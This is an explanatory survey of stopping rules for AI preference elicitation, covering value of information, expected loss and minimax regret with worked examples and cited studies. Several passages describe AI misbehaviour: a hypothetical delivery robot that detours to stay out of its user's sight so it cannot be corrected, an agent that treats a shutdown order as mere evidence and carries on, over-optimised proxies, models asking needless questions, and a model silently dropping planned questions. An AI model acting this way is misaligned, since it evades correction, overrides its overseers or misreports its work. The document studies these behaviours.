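# When an AI Has Learned Enough About Human Preferences to Optimise Hard

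## The decision to stop asking and start optimising

Preference elicitation means learning what a person wants by asking questions, offering comparisons or watching demonstrations, usually so that someone or something else can decide for them. The learner may be a medical decision aid, a shopping assistant, a household robot or a language model. Answering questions takes time and patience, and no practical number of them reveals a person's preferences completely. The learner therefore has to act while still partly ignorant, and it needs a stopping rule, which is a condition checked after each answer to decide whether to ask again or act. How much care the rule needs depends on what the learner will do with what it has learned. If a film recommender stops one question too early, the person wastes an evening. An error of the same size may do far more damage when an agent searches an enormous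 range of plans for the one that scores highest on the preferences it has learned.

The problem comes from decision analysis, which uses probabilities and utilities to advise on hard choices and was applied early in medicine. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) studied prenatal testing in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*. Two tests could detect Down's syndrome in the fetus, and both raised the risk of miscarriage. The standard advice was to test every woman over 35, as though all of them weighed a miscarriage against a missed diagnosis in the same way. Chajewska and colleagues' program instead asked each woman about her preferences, and stopped when the expected loss from its recommendation fell below a preset threshold.

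The same problem later arose in robotics as reward learning, where a machine has to learn the numerical objective it should pursue. The robot in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) stops asking questions once the burden on the human outweighs the information it gains. The stakes are higher in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. The essay *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* recalls one naive early plan, which was to infer human values from a huge record of human behaviour and then train an AI to maximise the result. Under that plan, everything depends on a single decision to commit. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, opens with Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people who start a machine they cannot interfere with had better be "quite sure"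 of the purpose they put into it. A stopping rule sets a numerical threshold for being "quite sure".

### Utility, queries and regret

A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person likes better. When an option can lead to several outcomes, its utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by probability. A plain ranking would be easier to obtain, but it cannot show how much worse the second-best choice is. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) point out in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* that without this information, nobody can tell whether a decent choice is good enough or whether another question is worth asking.

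A query is one request to the person for a comparison, a judgement or a demonstration. Medical researchers often use a query called the "standard gamble", in which they describe a health condition and offer an imaginary pill that either cures it, with some probability, or causes a painless death. The patient's answer puts a bound on the utility of living with the condition. People find such questions hard and answer them inconsistently, so Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, gives each query a penalty and each answer some chance of being wrong.

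The agent starts with probabilities over the utility functions the person might have. Chajewska and colleagues estimated these starting probabilities from an earlier study's interviews with 51 women. Each answer the person gives shifts probability towards the functions that make that answer likely. The posterior is the updated probabilities given all the answers so far.

Everything the agent is able to find and carry out makes up its option set. Regret compares the option it picks with the best one in that set, by the person's true preferences:

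regret(x) = u(b) − u(x)

Here u is the person's true utility function, x is the chosen option and b is the option in the set with the highest u. The agent does not know u, so it can only compute what its regret would be under each utility function it still considers possible.

In a small example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person wants office supplies and values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ can be anything from 0 to 1. The person first makes two items. A robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose the person makes two staples when θ is below one third, two paperclips when it is above two thirds, and one of each in between.

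If the robot sees two staples, it knows only that θ is below one third. Anywhere in that range, 90 staples are worth at least 60, while neither alternative is worth more than 50. The robot can therefore choose the 90 staples with zero regret, even though it has learned little about the person.

One item of each kind leaves the robot in a worse position. θ now lies between one third and two thirds, and the best choice on average is 50 of each, worth 50. If θ is really 0.6, 90 paperclips would have been worth 54, so the regret is 4. The regret reaches 10 at either end of the range, and its average over the posterior, the expected loss, is about 3.3. The minimax regret, which is the smallest worst-case regret that any option offers, is 10, because making 90 of a single item could leave the person 30 worse off than the best choice would.

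### Three options and one unknown weight

A simpler version of the same problem is enough for comparing stopping rules. A person judges options by two scores and cares about the first with weight w and about the second with weight 1 − w:

utility = w × (first score) + (1 − w) × (second score)

The agent knows this formula and every score, but not w. Before the first query, it treats all values of w between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It has to choose one of three options.

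| Option | First score | Second score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10w |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Choosing A or B is a bet on what the person cares about. C is a compromise, worth 6 to the person whatever w is. An honest answer to a question such as "do you prefer A to C?" narrows the possible range of w.

### Proxies and optimisation pressure

The agent in that example has the advantage of knowing the right formula and having only three options. To train a chat assistant by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's choices between pairs of responses, fit a neural network that predicts those choices, and train the assistant towards responses that the network scores highly. The network's score is a proxy, a learned objective that the system optimises in place of the true one. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*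 (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) models the true reward, which nobody observes, separately from the proxy, which is learned from a finite number of comparisons.

Optimisation pressure is how far the agent's behaviour moves towards the maximum of the proxy. Aouad and colleagues cap it by limiting how far the trained system's responses may diverge statistically from those of the system before optimisation. If the limit is zero, the proxy has no influence. At the other extreme, *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes probability concentrating on the candidates where the proxy is highest. Strong optimisation means searching a large set of options for the proxy's maximum with little or no restraint. A wider search is more likely to find an option that the proxy badly overrates. This is one form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people optimise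 for it.

### Four inputs to a stopping rule

Any rule for when to stop asking must account for what the agent knows, what it can do, how much loss is acceptable and what happens afterwards.

An AI's knowledge of someone's preferences is its posterior, which can still be poor after many questions. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, simulated people choosing among 15 alternatives, which allow 105 pairwise comparisons. At the highest noise level they tried, even all 105 answers identified the best alternative in only 67.5% of runs. Because running out of questions is different from having learned enough, their program reports whether it stopped because the error bound met its threshold, the budget ran out, or no pair remained. The posterior also depends on an assumption about how answers relate to preferences. If that assumption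 is wrong (misspecification), the posterior can be narrow but concentrated on the wrong preferences.

Whether an agent knows enough also depends on which options it has. As Boutilier and colleagues note, preferences about things the agent cannot do have no direct bearing on its choice. Neither do fine distinctions among options that are clearly worse than another. If a fourth option scoring 10 on both counts were added to A, B and C, the agent would not need to ask about w at all. New options can also reopen a settled choice, and a more capable agent has more of them. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there harmlessly. A superintelligent robot maximising an arbitrary objective, by contrast, may rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.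 Neither robot knows anything about human preferences, but only the second is capable enough for that ignorance to do much harm. A verdict reached for a weak agent therefore does not carry over to a strong one.

Someone must judge how much loss to tolerate, because no number of answers can settle that. The strictest choice is to tolerate none. *Complexity of Terminating Preference Elicitation* (2009) studies elections run this way, in which the organiser stops collecting votes as soon as one candidate must win however the missing preferences turn out. Under this standard, it may take many questions to separate two nearly tied options, even though either would do. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek instead let the user set a tolerance, such as accepting any alternative whose priority is within 5% of the best, while the system's designer sets the acceptable risk of exceeding it. In the prenatal study,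 when Chajewska and colleagues tightened their threshold, the average number of questions rose from between 2.3 and 3.9, depending on the mother's age, to between 5.9 and 9.0.

The last input, what happens after the agent acts, gets too little attention because the classic models fix it in advance. In Boutilier's model, every decision is a "terminal action" that gives the agent its utility and ends the process. The office-supplies robot likewise has a learning phase followed by a deployment phase in which it gets no further evidence. Both agents therefore have to do all their learning beforehand.

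*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant trained to help people build houses in Minecraft. The assistant starts work without knowing which of more than 10^400 possible houses the person has in mind. In one case it built the walls too high. The person broke one of the surplus blocks, and the assistant inferred the right height and removed the others. A misplaced block loses one point and removing it restores the point, so an early mistake does little lasting harm. Some jobs also need less knowledge than others, so the assistant can dig a foundation long before it knows enough to place the final decorations. An agent that can ask again and undo its actions can reasonably act on a posterior that would be far too vague for an irreversible choice.

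### Ceasing to ask, to update and to defer

People who say that an agent has "finished learning" may mean that it no longer asks, that it no longer changes its mind, or that it no longer lets people overrule it. One of these can be true without the others.

The Minecraft assistant can only move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, so it can't ask questions, but it keeps updating by watching what the person builds. In its deployment phase, the office-supplies robot neither asks nor updates. Its posterior stays as it was at the end of the learning phase, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the best it can do is act as though the average of that posterior were the truth.

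An AI that updates on what its user tells it will not necessarily ask the user what they want. An essay on Arbital, an online reference on AI alignment, describes a delivery robot that thinks it 60% likely that its user wants a parcel at home and 40% likely that the user wants it at the office. Delivering to the right address is worth 1 and to the wrong one 0. The robot adopts the more likely hypothesis and maximises value under it, so it heads for the house. Its route passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch. If the user objected, the robot would understand and go to the office, but that would be a failure by its present objective, so it takes a long detour to stay out of the user's sight.

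One repair is to define the robot's goal as whatever its posterior will favour after all its interactions with the user, including future ones. Going straight home is then worth 0.6, while going via the restaurant is worth 1 if the user speaks up when the address is wrong. The difference of 0.4 is the value of information, the expected improvement in the decision from hearing an answer before choosing, so the repaired robot seeks out its user.

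Deference is a separate matter. It means letting people correct, overrule or switch off the agent, which requires no learning. A washing machine stops when its owner presses the button, without having learned anything about the owner's preferences. An agent can also keep learning after it has stopped deferring. It could treat an order to shut down as more evidence about what the person wants, weigh it against its other evidence, and carry on working.

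## Stopping when the next question costs more than it is worth

The delivery robot that passes its user's restaurant gains 0.4 by giving the user a chance to speak. That figure is a value of information, and it leads to a stopping rule as soon as someone puts a price on questions in the same units. The agent keeps asking while some question is worth more than it costs, and then acts. For any question,

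value of information = (expected utility of the best option after the answer, averaged over the possible answers) − (expected utility of the best option now)

In the example with options A, B and C, the agent treats every w from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A and B are each worth 5 on average and C is worth 6, so without asking anything, it would choose C. Suppose it first asks whether the person prefers A to B, which is true if w is above one half. After a yes, w lies between 0.5 and 1 and averages 0.75, so A is worth 7.5. After a no, B is likewise worth 7.5. The agent can expect 7.5 either way, compared with 6 from choosing C at once, so the question is worth 1.5.

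If the agent knew w exactly, it would choose A when w is above 0.6 and B when w is below 0.4, and each would then be worth 8 on average. In the remaining fifth of cases it would choose C, which is worth 6. The overall average would be 7.6, so after the first answer all further questions together can add only 0.1. If that answer was yes, the agent can gain the 0.1 by asking whether the person prefers A to C, because C beats A when w is between 0.5 and 0.6. The agent should ask only the first question if each one subtracts 0.2 from the total value, and both if each subtracts 0.05.

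After both questions the agent may know only that w is between 0.6 and 1, but nothing more about w is worth learning, because A is best across the whole range. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in general, if an agent would do the same thing whatever the answer, the answer does not change its expected utility on average. The paper also proves that an answer cannot make things worse on average, provided that the agent updates its beliefs correctly and has the same options before and after. Under those conditions, the only reason to stop asking is the cost of the question. A question can still be worth asking for other reasons, such as getting the user's permission. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) lists a change in authorisation, alongside a change in beliefs, among the things that can give an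 answer value.

The 0.1 left over after the first answer is also the agent's expected loss if it acts then. If it picks A, its regret is zero when w is above 0.6 and averages 0.5 in the one case in five when w is below 0.6. The expected loss of the best current option is always the most that further questions could gain. An agent whose expected loss is smaller than the cost of a single question can therefore stop without working out what each question would be worth.

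### Stopping on expected loss in prenatal testing

Chajewska and colleagues' program uses value of information to choose each question and expected loss to decide when to stop. Its model of prenatal testing has 108 possible outcomes, such as a miscarriage caused by the test followed by an inability to conceive. Each has a utility between 0 and 1.

The program starts with the probabilities estimated from earlier interviews and looks for the best strategy, which specifies which test to take, if any, and whether to end the pregnancy given the result. Uncertainty about the woman's utilities adds little work, because a strategy's expected utility depends only on the average utility of each outcome. The program can therefore solve the problem as if those averages were her actual utilities.

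The program then estimates the expected loss. It draws many utility functions at random from its current distribution, finds the best strategy for each, and averages how much a woman with those utilities would lose by following the recommended strategy instead. If this average is below the threshold, the program stops and makes its recommendation.

Otherwise the program asks a standard-gamble question. The answer shows whether the woman's utility for an outcome is above or below p, the gamble's probability of success. The program has to choose the outcome and p, which can take infinitely many values. Chajewska and colleagues prove that, when utilities are statistically independent, the most valuable p is always one at which two candidate strategies tie, so the program only has to compare a short list of questions. In the example above, A and B tie at one half, which is the best p for the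 first question. After the woman answers, the program updates its distribution and starts the cycle again.

In a conventional interview, the researcher stays with one outcome and adjusts p until the patient cannot decide, which is where people's answers are least reliable. The program instead moves between outcomes, and its first question was typically about 0.4 away from the woman's point of indifference, far enough for the question to be easy.

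Chajewska and colleagues tested the program on a fifth of their 51 recorded utility functions at a time, estimating the starting distribution from the rest, until they had tested it on every woman's. With the looser threshold, the program's recommendations fell short of the women's best options by an average of 0.01 to 0.04 in utility, depending on age. The tighter threshold reduced this loss to between 0.001 and 0.015 but took two to three times as many questions. The program usually overestimated the loss from its recommendations, so it tended to ask too many questions.

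The averages include some bad recommendations. Under the looser threshold, one woman lost 0.28, more than a quarter of the scale, and under the tighter one the worst loss was still 0.087. Any threshold on an average allows this, because a woman with rare preferences adds little to the expected loss, however badly the advice suits her. Only a rule based on the worst case, such as minimax regret, protects her directly. The program also assumed every answer was correct, and 51 women were too few for it to learn how one preference predicts another.

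### Questions that are useful only together

The program calculates a question's value as if it would act as soon as it got the answer. This is called myopic, or one-step, value of information. The full calculation would have to consider every series of questions and answers that might follow, and the number of these grows very quickly. Boutilier built a small example in which the one-step method fails completely.

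In one example, six outcomes are arranged in a circle. A person values two neighbouring outcomes at about 0.95 each and the other four at about 0.05 each, but the agent does not know which neighbouring pair the person prefers. The agent has seven options. Six are coin tosses, each between two neighbouring outcomes, and the seventh delivers a safe outcome worth about 0.75. Before the agent asks any questions, each coin toss is worth 0.35 on average, far less than the safe option.

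Asking whether the person loves one particular outcome can at best cut the six possible pairs to two. If the agent then guessed between them, it would get 0.95 if right and 0.5 if wrong, because the two pairs share an outcome. The average, 0.725, is below the safe option's 0.75. No single answer can change the agent's choice, so every question has a one-step value of zero, and a myopic agent takes the safe option without asking. Yet two or three reliable answers would identify the pair and raise the expected utility to 0.95. Boutilier deducts 0.02 per question, so the agent forgoes a gain of 0.2 to avoid a deduction of at most 0.06.

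A threshold on expected loss would catch the mistake, because the safe option's expected loss is 0.2 and a sensible threshold would be lower. But the agent would still need to choose a question, and because it values them all at zero, it would have no reason to prefer a useful one.

Boutilier's solution was to treat the whole interview as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of acting in steps when the true state of affairs is hidden. Here the hidden state is the person's utility function, which stays fixed. At each step the agent either asks a query or makes its final decision. Leaving out a discount for delay, the value V of holding a posterior P is the larger of two quantities:

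- act now: the expected utility of the best decision under P
- ask: the average of V over the posteriors that the answer might produce, minus the price, for the best available query

Because V appears in its own definition, a question's worth includes the worth of every later question it makes possible. The agent stops when acting now is at least as good as asking.

This is the correct rule for an agent whose model of the person is right, but it is hard to compute. There are infinitely many possible posteriors, so Boutilier had to approximate V with simple curves fitted in advance. For a problem with only four outcomes and six decisions, the fitting took more than three hours on a 2002 computer. The agent could then choose each move in a few hundredths of a second, but because the approximation was loose, it often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions. Looking only a short way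 ahead is a compromise that needs less computation. *GUIDE* (2026), a system that elicits preferences through a language model, can optionally take into account whether a first question would lead to a more informative second one.

### Stopping when answers carry little information

Many robotics researchers measure a question by how much the agent learns from it, regardless of how the agent will use the knowledge. They measure uncertainty as entropy, in bits. A reliable answer to a yes-or-no question provides one bit if the agent thought both answers equally likely, and less if it could partly predict the answer. A question's information gain is how much the agent expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty.

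*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) uses information gain to choose questions for robots that show a person two movements and ask which is better. The gain is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say, minus the person's own uncertainty about what to say. A choice between reaching for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second scores badly, because the person can barely tell the two apart. An older method, designed to rule out as many hypotheses as possible, favoured questions like this. It could even rate a choice between two identical movements as the best question available.

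Bıyık and colleagues then subtracted a cost from each question's information gain and proved that the robot should stop if and only if even the best remaining question costs more than the information it provides. Answers overlap in what they reveal, so a series of questions cannot yield more information than the sum of what each would yield alone. If the best single question has a net loss, a series of ten must lose at least ten times as much. The robot therefore loses nothing by looking only one question ahead when it decides whether to stop. In Boutilier's circle, the first question has no decision value but provides 0.92 bits about which pair the person loves, so a robot that valued information would ask it if it cost less than 0.92 bits.

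The proof has a gap, however, because it treats the series of questions as fixed in advance, while a real robot chooses its second question after hearing the first answer. Suppose an agent thinks it 90% likely that a person has ordinary preferences, and spreads the other 10% evenly over sixteen unusual possibilities. It can ask any yes-or-no question, at a cost of half a bit each. The most informative first question is whether the person's preferences are ordinary, which yields only 0.47 bits, so under the theorem the agent should stop. But if the preferences are unusual, four more questions would each yield a full bit for the same half-bit cost. Since there is a 10% chance of this, the whole plan has an expected net gain of 0.17 bits. A later paper, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), repeats the theorem and acknowledges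 that information gain lacks the mathematical property that would guarantee good results from choosing questions one at a time.

The experiments support the rule only modestly. Bıyık and colleagues used 100 simulated users to set the cost of a question and another 100 to test the rule, on four tasks that included driving and reaching with a robot arm. The robots stopped close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest. But the researchers had chosen the cost so that the robots would stop roughly when learning levelled off, and they scored the result by the same measure, information minus cost. In their studies with real people, everyone answered a fixed 30 questions, so those studies did not test the stopping rule.

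A deeper problem is that the number of bits a question yields does not measure how much the answer would improve the choice. In the example of A, B and C, once the person has said that they prefer A to B, w is between 0.5 and 1. Asking whether w is above 0.75 yields one bit but is worth nothing to an agent about to choose, because A remains the best option after either answer. Asking whether the person prefers A to C yields 0.72 bits and is worth 0.1. An agent that maximises information asks the first question. If answers are free of error, it may never stop, because a question that halves the remaining range always yields one bit, however narrow the range. Bıyık and colleagues' robots do stop, because people's answers become unreliable when the options are nearly alike. The stopping point then depends on how well people can tell similar options apart, which may have little to do with how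 much a mistake would matter to them.

Information gain makes more sense when the agent does not yet know what choices it will face, since anything it learns about the person may be useful later. A designer can also count only information about the predictions that matter. *VISTA* (2026), which adapts a language model to a user's values from a few survey answers, picks the questions expected to be most informative about how the user would answer a chosen set of target questions. It stops when the best remaining question scores below a set fraction of the first question's score.

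### Language models that decide whether to ask

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the two measures directly in an assistant that handles ambiguous requests. A language model lists five things the user might mean and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. It then drafts several clarifying questions. For each question, it simulates the user's answer under each meaning, writes the reply it would give after that answer, and scores the reply. The assistant asks the best question only if its average score, minus a penalty for the words the user has to read and write, is higher than the average score for replying at once.

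For comparison, the researchers built one version that scores its certainty about what the user means instead of the quality of its reply, and another that keeps asking questions until its certainty passes a threshold. With GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, these versions gave answers of similar quality but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as the original. With a much smaller model, the original assistant reached its best score, 0.55 out of 1, after an average of 5.6 questions, while the version that sought certainty asked up to nine and never scored above 0.54.

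Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested the assistant on simulated cooking tasks, where the user has unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, it satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences. A model that other researchers had trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The assistant did about six points better than a baseline that always asked, so part of its advantage must come from how it uses the answers.

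In another test, the user could reject a poor reply and correct it. Replying could therefore reveal the user's preferences, as a question would, and the assistant asked fewer questions. Counting corrections, it needed fewer clarifications in total than the other methods. Language models played the users throughout. The assistant also looks only one step ahead, so it could fall into Boutilier's trap.

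All these calculations depend on the model's own estimates of what the user wants and how much an answer would help. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied a similar rule to a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives separately for each condition. One alternative was to stop asking once the model's stated confidence passed a fixed level, but the best level depended on the penalty for each question. In a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash that combined guessing animals with diagnosing diseases, the best level was 0.9 when the penalty was 0.01 and 0.5 when it was 0.10.

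In the same test, the rule did worse as the penalty for each question rose. At 0.05 it scored 5.01, against 3.65 for the best alternative. At 0.10 it fell behind, with 1.38 against 2.28, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, when an agent that asked nothing would have scored 0. An agent with accurate beliefs that follows the rule does at least as well on average as one that acts at once, because it asks only when it expects to gain by asking. The model probably overestimated how much the answers to its questions would help. Dong and colleagues found its probabilities less trustworthy for diagnosis, where a correct answer was worth ten times as much as in the animal game.

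Most assistants ask or act without making this calculation, and they err both by asking needlessly and by acting too soon. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents 4,320 problems in which a group must, for example, schedule a meeting or choose an apartment. In some, one of the group's preferences was missing, but the best choice was the same whatever that preference was, so the model should have acted. Others required a question or a change to impossible requirements. GPT-6 Astra made the right kind of decision 93% of the time, and 303 of its 321 errors were on problems where it already had enough information to act, as were 468 of Claude 5 Sonnet's 551 errors.

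Some of this needless caution came from the prompts. The researchers also tested Astra on a separate set of paired problems, where one problem needed action and the other wasn't yet ready for it. Astra got both right 77% of the time, and 98% of the time when the researchers spelled out what each kind of response had to contain. A model isn't weighing the value of an answer in any stable way if its decision to ask depends this much on how the prompt describes the reply.

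Claude Opus 4.8 made the opposite mistake in *Beyond Correctness* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026), asking too few questions when it turned vague requests into database queries. The 171 tasks contained 3.6 ambiguities each on average, and the model could ask a simulated user about them. It got 64.9% of the tasks right when told to ask two questions and 88.9% when told to ask ten, but about half of the ten were about points that made no difference or that the user could not answer. When asked to plan its questions first, the model planned 4.1 on average but asked only 3.3, because it became confident after a few answers and dropped the rest without saying so. The two studies may disagree because Li, Lin and colleagues' problems state every possibility, whereas with a vague database request the model has to work out what is missing.

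Researchers have tried to correct these habits without computing the value of each question. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given only instructions either asked about every request or asked too vaguely to learn anything. They trained a model with two rewards, one for asking when the request is ambiguous and one for questions whose answers make the correct reply more likely. Li, Gong and colleagues instead moved the list of planned questions out of the model's text into a separate queue. The model can add to the queue or delete from it, but cannot submit its work until the queue is empty. Compared with planning by prompt alone, the share of ambiguities the model asked about rose from 80.8% to 87.5%, and the share of tasks where it gave a wrong answer with an ambiguity still open fell from 10.5% to 8.2%. The queue stops the model from forgetting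 a question, but the model still decides which questions are safe to delete.

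## Stopping when the worst possible regret is small

The rules so far depend on the agent's probabilities, which may be badly wrong. Even when they are right, a low average loss can hide a serious one, as it did in the prenatal study. Another group of rules leaves probabilities out of the final decision. The agent tracks only which utility functions the answers have not ruled out, and stops when its choice would be nearly the best under all of them.

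Wang and Boutilier's *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* defines the measure in three steps. Let U be the set of utility functions that fit the answers so far.

- pairwise regret of x against y: the largest value of u(y) − u(x) for any u in U
- maximum regret of x: its largest pairwise regret against any option
- minimax regret: the smallest maximum regret of any option

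The agent asks questions until the minimax regret falls below a tolerance, and then takes the option that achieves it. If the person's true utility function is in U, no available option can beat this choice by more than the minimax regret, so the choice is optimal if the minimax regret is zero.

Each honest answer can only remove functions from U, so minimax regret never rises as the agent learns more. Expected loss can rise, because a surprising answer may leave the agent less sure what to do.

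In the example with options A, B and C, suppose the agent must pick one option and cannot choose at random. The table gives each option's maximum regret before any questions and after the person says they prefer A to B.

| Option | w between 0 and 1 | w between 0.5 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 (if w is 0, B is best) | 1 (if w is 0.5, C is best) |
| B | 10 (if w is 1, A is best) | 10 (if w is 1, A is best) |
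| C | 4 (if w is 0 or 1) | 4 (if w is 1, A is best) |
| Minimax regret | 4, by choosing C | 1, by choosing A |

With a tolerance of 1.5, the agent would stop after this answer and take A. With a tolerance of 0.5, it would also ask whether the person prefers A to C, and either reply would bring the minimax regret to zero. The agent in the previous section, which had a penalty of 0.2 per question, stopped after the first answer, when its expected loss was 0.1 and its worst possible loss was 1.

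Minimax regret is less cautious than maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the highest worst-case utility. After the first answer, a maximin agent would still take C, which is certain to be worth 6, because A might be worth only 5. It would risk losing 4 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

### Choosing questions that lower the worst case

A tolerance determines when to stop asking questions, but not which questions to ask. Boutilier and colleagues compared several ways of choosing questions for a program that keeps an upper and a lower bound on each number in the person's utility function. In one strategy, "halve largest gap", the program asks about the midpoint of the widest interval. In another, "current solution", it finds the option with the smallest maximum regret and the rival that could beat that option by the most, then asks only about numbers that affect at least one of the two.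 Halving the largest gap has better theoretical guarantees because it reduces uncertainty evenly, but the current solution strategy worked much better in practice.

In the example, halving the gap after the first answer means asking whether w is above 0.75, which the previous section showed would not help with the choice. The other strategy compares the current solution, A, with its strongest rival, C, which settles which option to choose.

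Wang and Boutilier found that being pessimistic about the answers as well, by judging each question by its less helpful answer, works very badly. Often every question has some possible answer that leaves the minimax regret unchanged, so every question scores zero and the program stops asking. They simulated a bidder in three auctions who could choose among 27 combinations of bids, with utilities between 0 and 1. In all 40 runs, the pessimistic program stalled within five questions. By then it could guarantee only that its regret was below 0.8 on average, and its actual regret averaged 0.3.

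Wang and Boutilier therefore weighted each answer's improvement by the probability of hearing that answer. They proved that while minimax regret is above zero, some question has a positive expected improvement, so the method never stalls. In the same auctions, the average guarantee fell below 0.1 within 20 questions and reached about 0.04 after 40. The method needs probabilities only to choose the questions, so if they are wrong, the program may ask more questions than necessary, but its guarantee still holds.

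The bidder's actual regret fell much faster than the guarantee. It was below 0.1 after five questions and close to zero after 20. Most of the later questions did little to improve the choice and mainly proved that it was already good.

### No regret with most of the reward unknown

The same rule can work for an agent that acts over many steps. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) studied agents whose actions move them between states with known probabilities. A reward function assigns a number to each pair of state and action. A policy specifies what to do in each state, and its value is the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. People find reward functions hard to specify because there are so many pairs, and because it is easy to confuse how good a state is in itself with how useful it is for reaching other good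 states.

A policy's regret is how far its value falls below that of the best policy under the same reward function. Each query in Regan and Boutilier's program tested whether the reward for one pairing was at least some number. To choose queries relevant to the current solution, the program multiplied the uncertainty about each reward by how often the chosen policy or its strongest rival would collect it. Rewards that neither policy would collect therefore got no weight, however uncertain they were.

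In 20 randomly generated problems, each with 10 states and 5 actions, the program had 50 unknown rewards to ask about. It reached zero minimax regret after fewer than 100 questions on average. By then it had asked no questions about most of the rewards and up to eight about each of a few important ones. Measured by the total width of the intervals, 67.8% of the original uncertainty about the reward function remained. Halving the largest gap cut that uncertainty to 15.6% but was worse at finding a good policy, because it reduced regret more slowly.

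In a second test, the program had to divide three units of computing resource between two servers as demand changed, a problem with 900 pairings of states and actions. After 200 questions, minimax regret was almost zero, and the program had asked about only 12% of the pairings. When it planned by maximin instead, it asked about 68% of them and its policies were worse.

Like the office-supplies robot that saw two staples, the program could find the best choice while knowing little about what the person wants. It had a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions, but, as in the auctions, proving that the answer was good took longer than finding it. A regret bound may fail once the agent's options change, and the simulated users never made a mistake.

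Another obstacle is that finding the policy with the smallest maximum regret is intractable in general, as Kim (2012) notes in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*. Kim offers an algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to the number of policies that are optimal for some reward function. For the server problem, Regan and Boutilier used an approximation that was off by well under 10% on average in their tests. But any error it makes is an underestimate of the regret, so an agent that relies on it to decide when to stop may do so before the regret is within its tolerance.

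### When the worst case and the average disagree

Worst-case and average rules can recommend different options. Suppose an agent believes there is a 95% chance that w is 1 and a 5% chance that w is 0. On average, A is worth 9.5 and C is worth 6, so an agent that minimises expected loss takes A. An agent that minimises maximum regret takes C, because A could leave the person 10 worse off and C at most 4. It would still take C if the chance that w is 0 were one in a million. The worst-case rule suits decisions where nobody trusts the probabilities or where a rare disaster is unacceptable, but a single far-fetched possibility can determine the choice.

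The two kinds of rule also stop at different times. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek simulated people choosing among alternatives and looked at runs in which the leading alternative had won all its direct comparisons. In 82.7 to 96.1% of these runs, depending on the scenario, a complete set of comparisons would have picked the same leader. Yet a worst-case test could certify at most 21.6% of these leaders, and at most 0.2% when there were 11 or more alternatives. A rule based on the posterior stopped early in 28 to 70% of runs. The loss exceeded the tolerance in at most 9.5% of the runs it stopped, just within the 10% risk that the researchers had set, although at the highest noise level the margin of error extended above 10%.

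Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2020), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*, combine the two approaches. They keep the three-step definition but replace the largest possible loss in the first step with an average over the posterior:

expected regret of x against y = average of max(0, u(y) − u(x))

The program then finds each option's largest expected regret against any rival, and picks the option for which this is smallest. That smallest value is the minimax expected regret. The program can stop when it falls below a set percentage of its starting value.

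The three measures give different numbers in the example with A, B and C, where the agent starts by treating all values of w as equally likely.

| What the agent knows | Choice | Minimax regret | Expected loss | Minimax expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w is between 0 and 1 | C | 4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| w is between 0.5 and 1 | A | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At the start, C loses to A when w is above 0.6 and to B when w is below 0.4, and each case adds 0.8 to the expected loss. The combined measure compares C with only one rival at a time, so it counts only one of these cases. It can never be higher than the expected loss and, despite the word "minimax", it gives no worst-case guarantee. If the combined rule and the pure worst-case rule both stopped at 20% of their starting values, the combined rule would stop after the first answer, with 12.5% left, while the worst-case rule would continue, with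 25% left.

The combined rule's main advantage is that it can recover from wrong answers. Under the worst-case rule, one wrong answer can permanently remove the person's true utility function from U, and the guarantee then no longer covers that function. With a posterior, a wrong answer only makes the true function less probable, and later answers can raise its probability again.

Bourdache and colleagues tested this on 50 problems of choosing what to pack from 100 items, with five objectives whose weights the program had to learn. Simulated users gave the wrong answer 24% of the time. A method that minimised worst-case regret and took every answer as true needed fewer questions than the combined method, but its recommendation had at most 90% of the best possible value in three-quarters of the problems, and never more than 94%. From the sixth question onwards, the combined method reached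 at least 95% in three-quarters of the problems. Stopping early was a bad sign here because it resulted from treating wrong answers as true.

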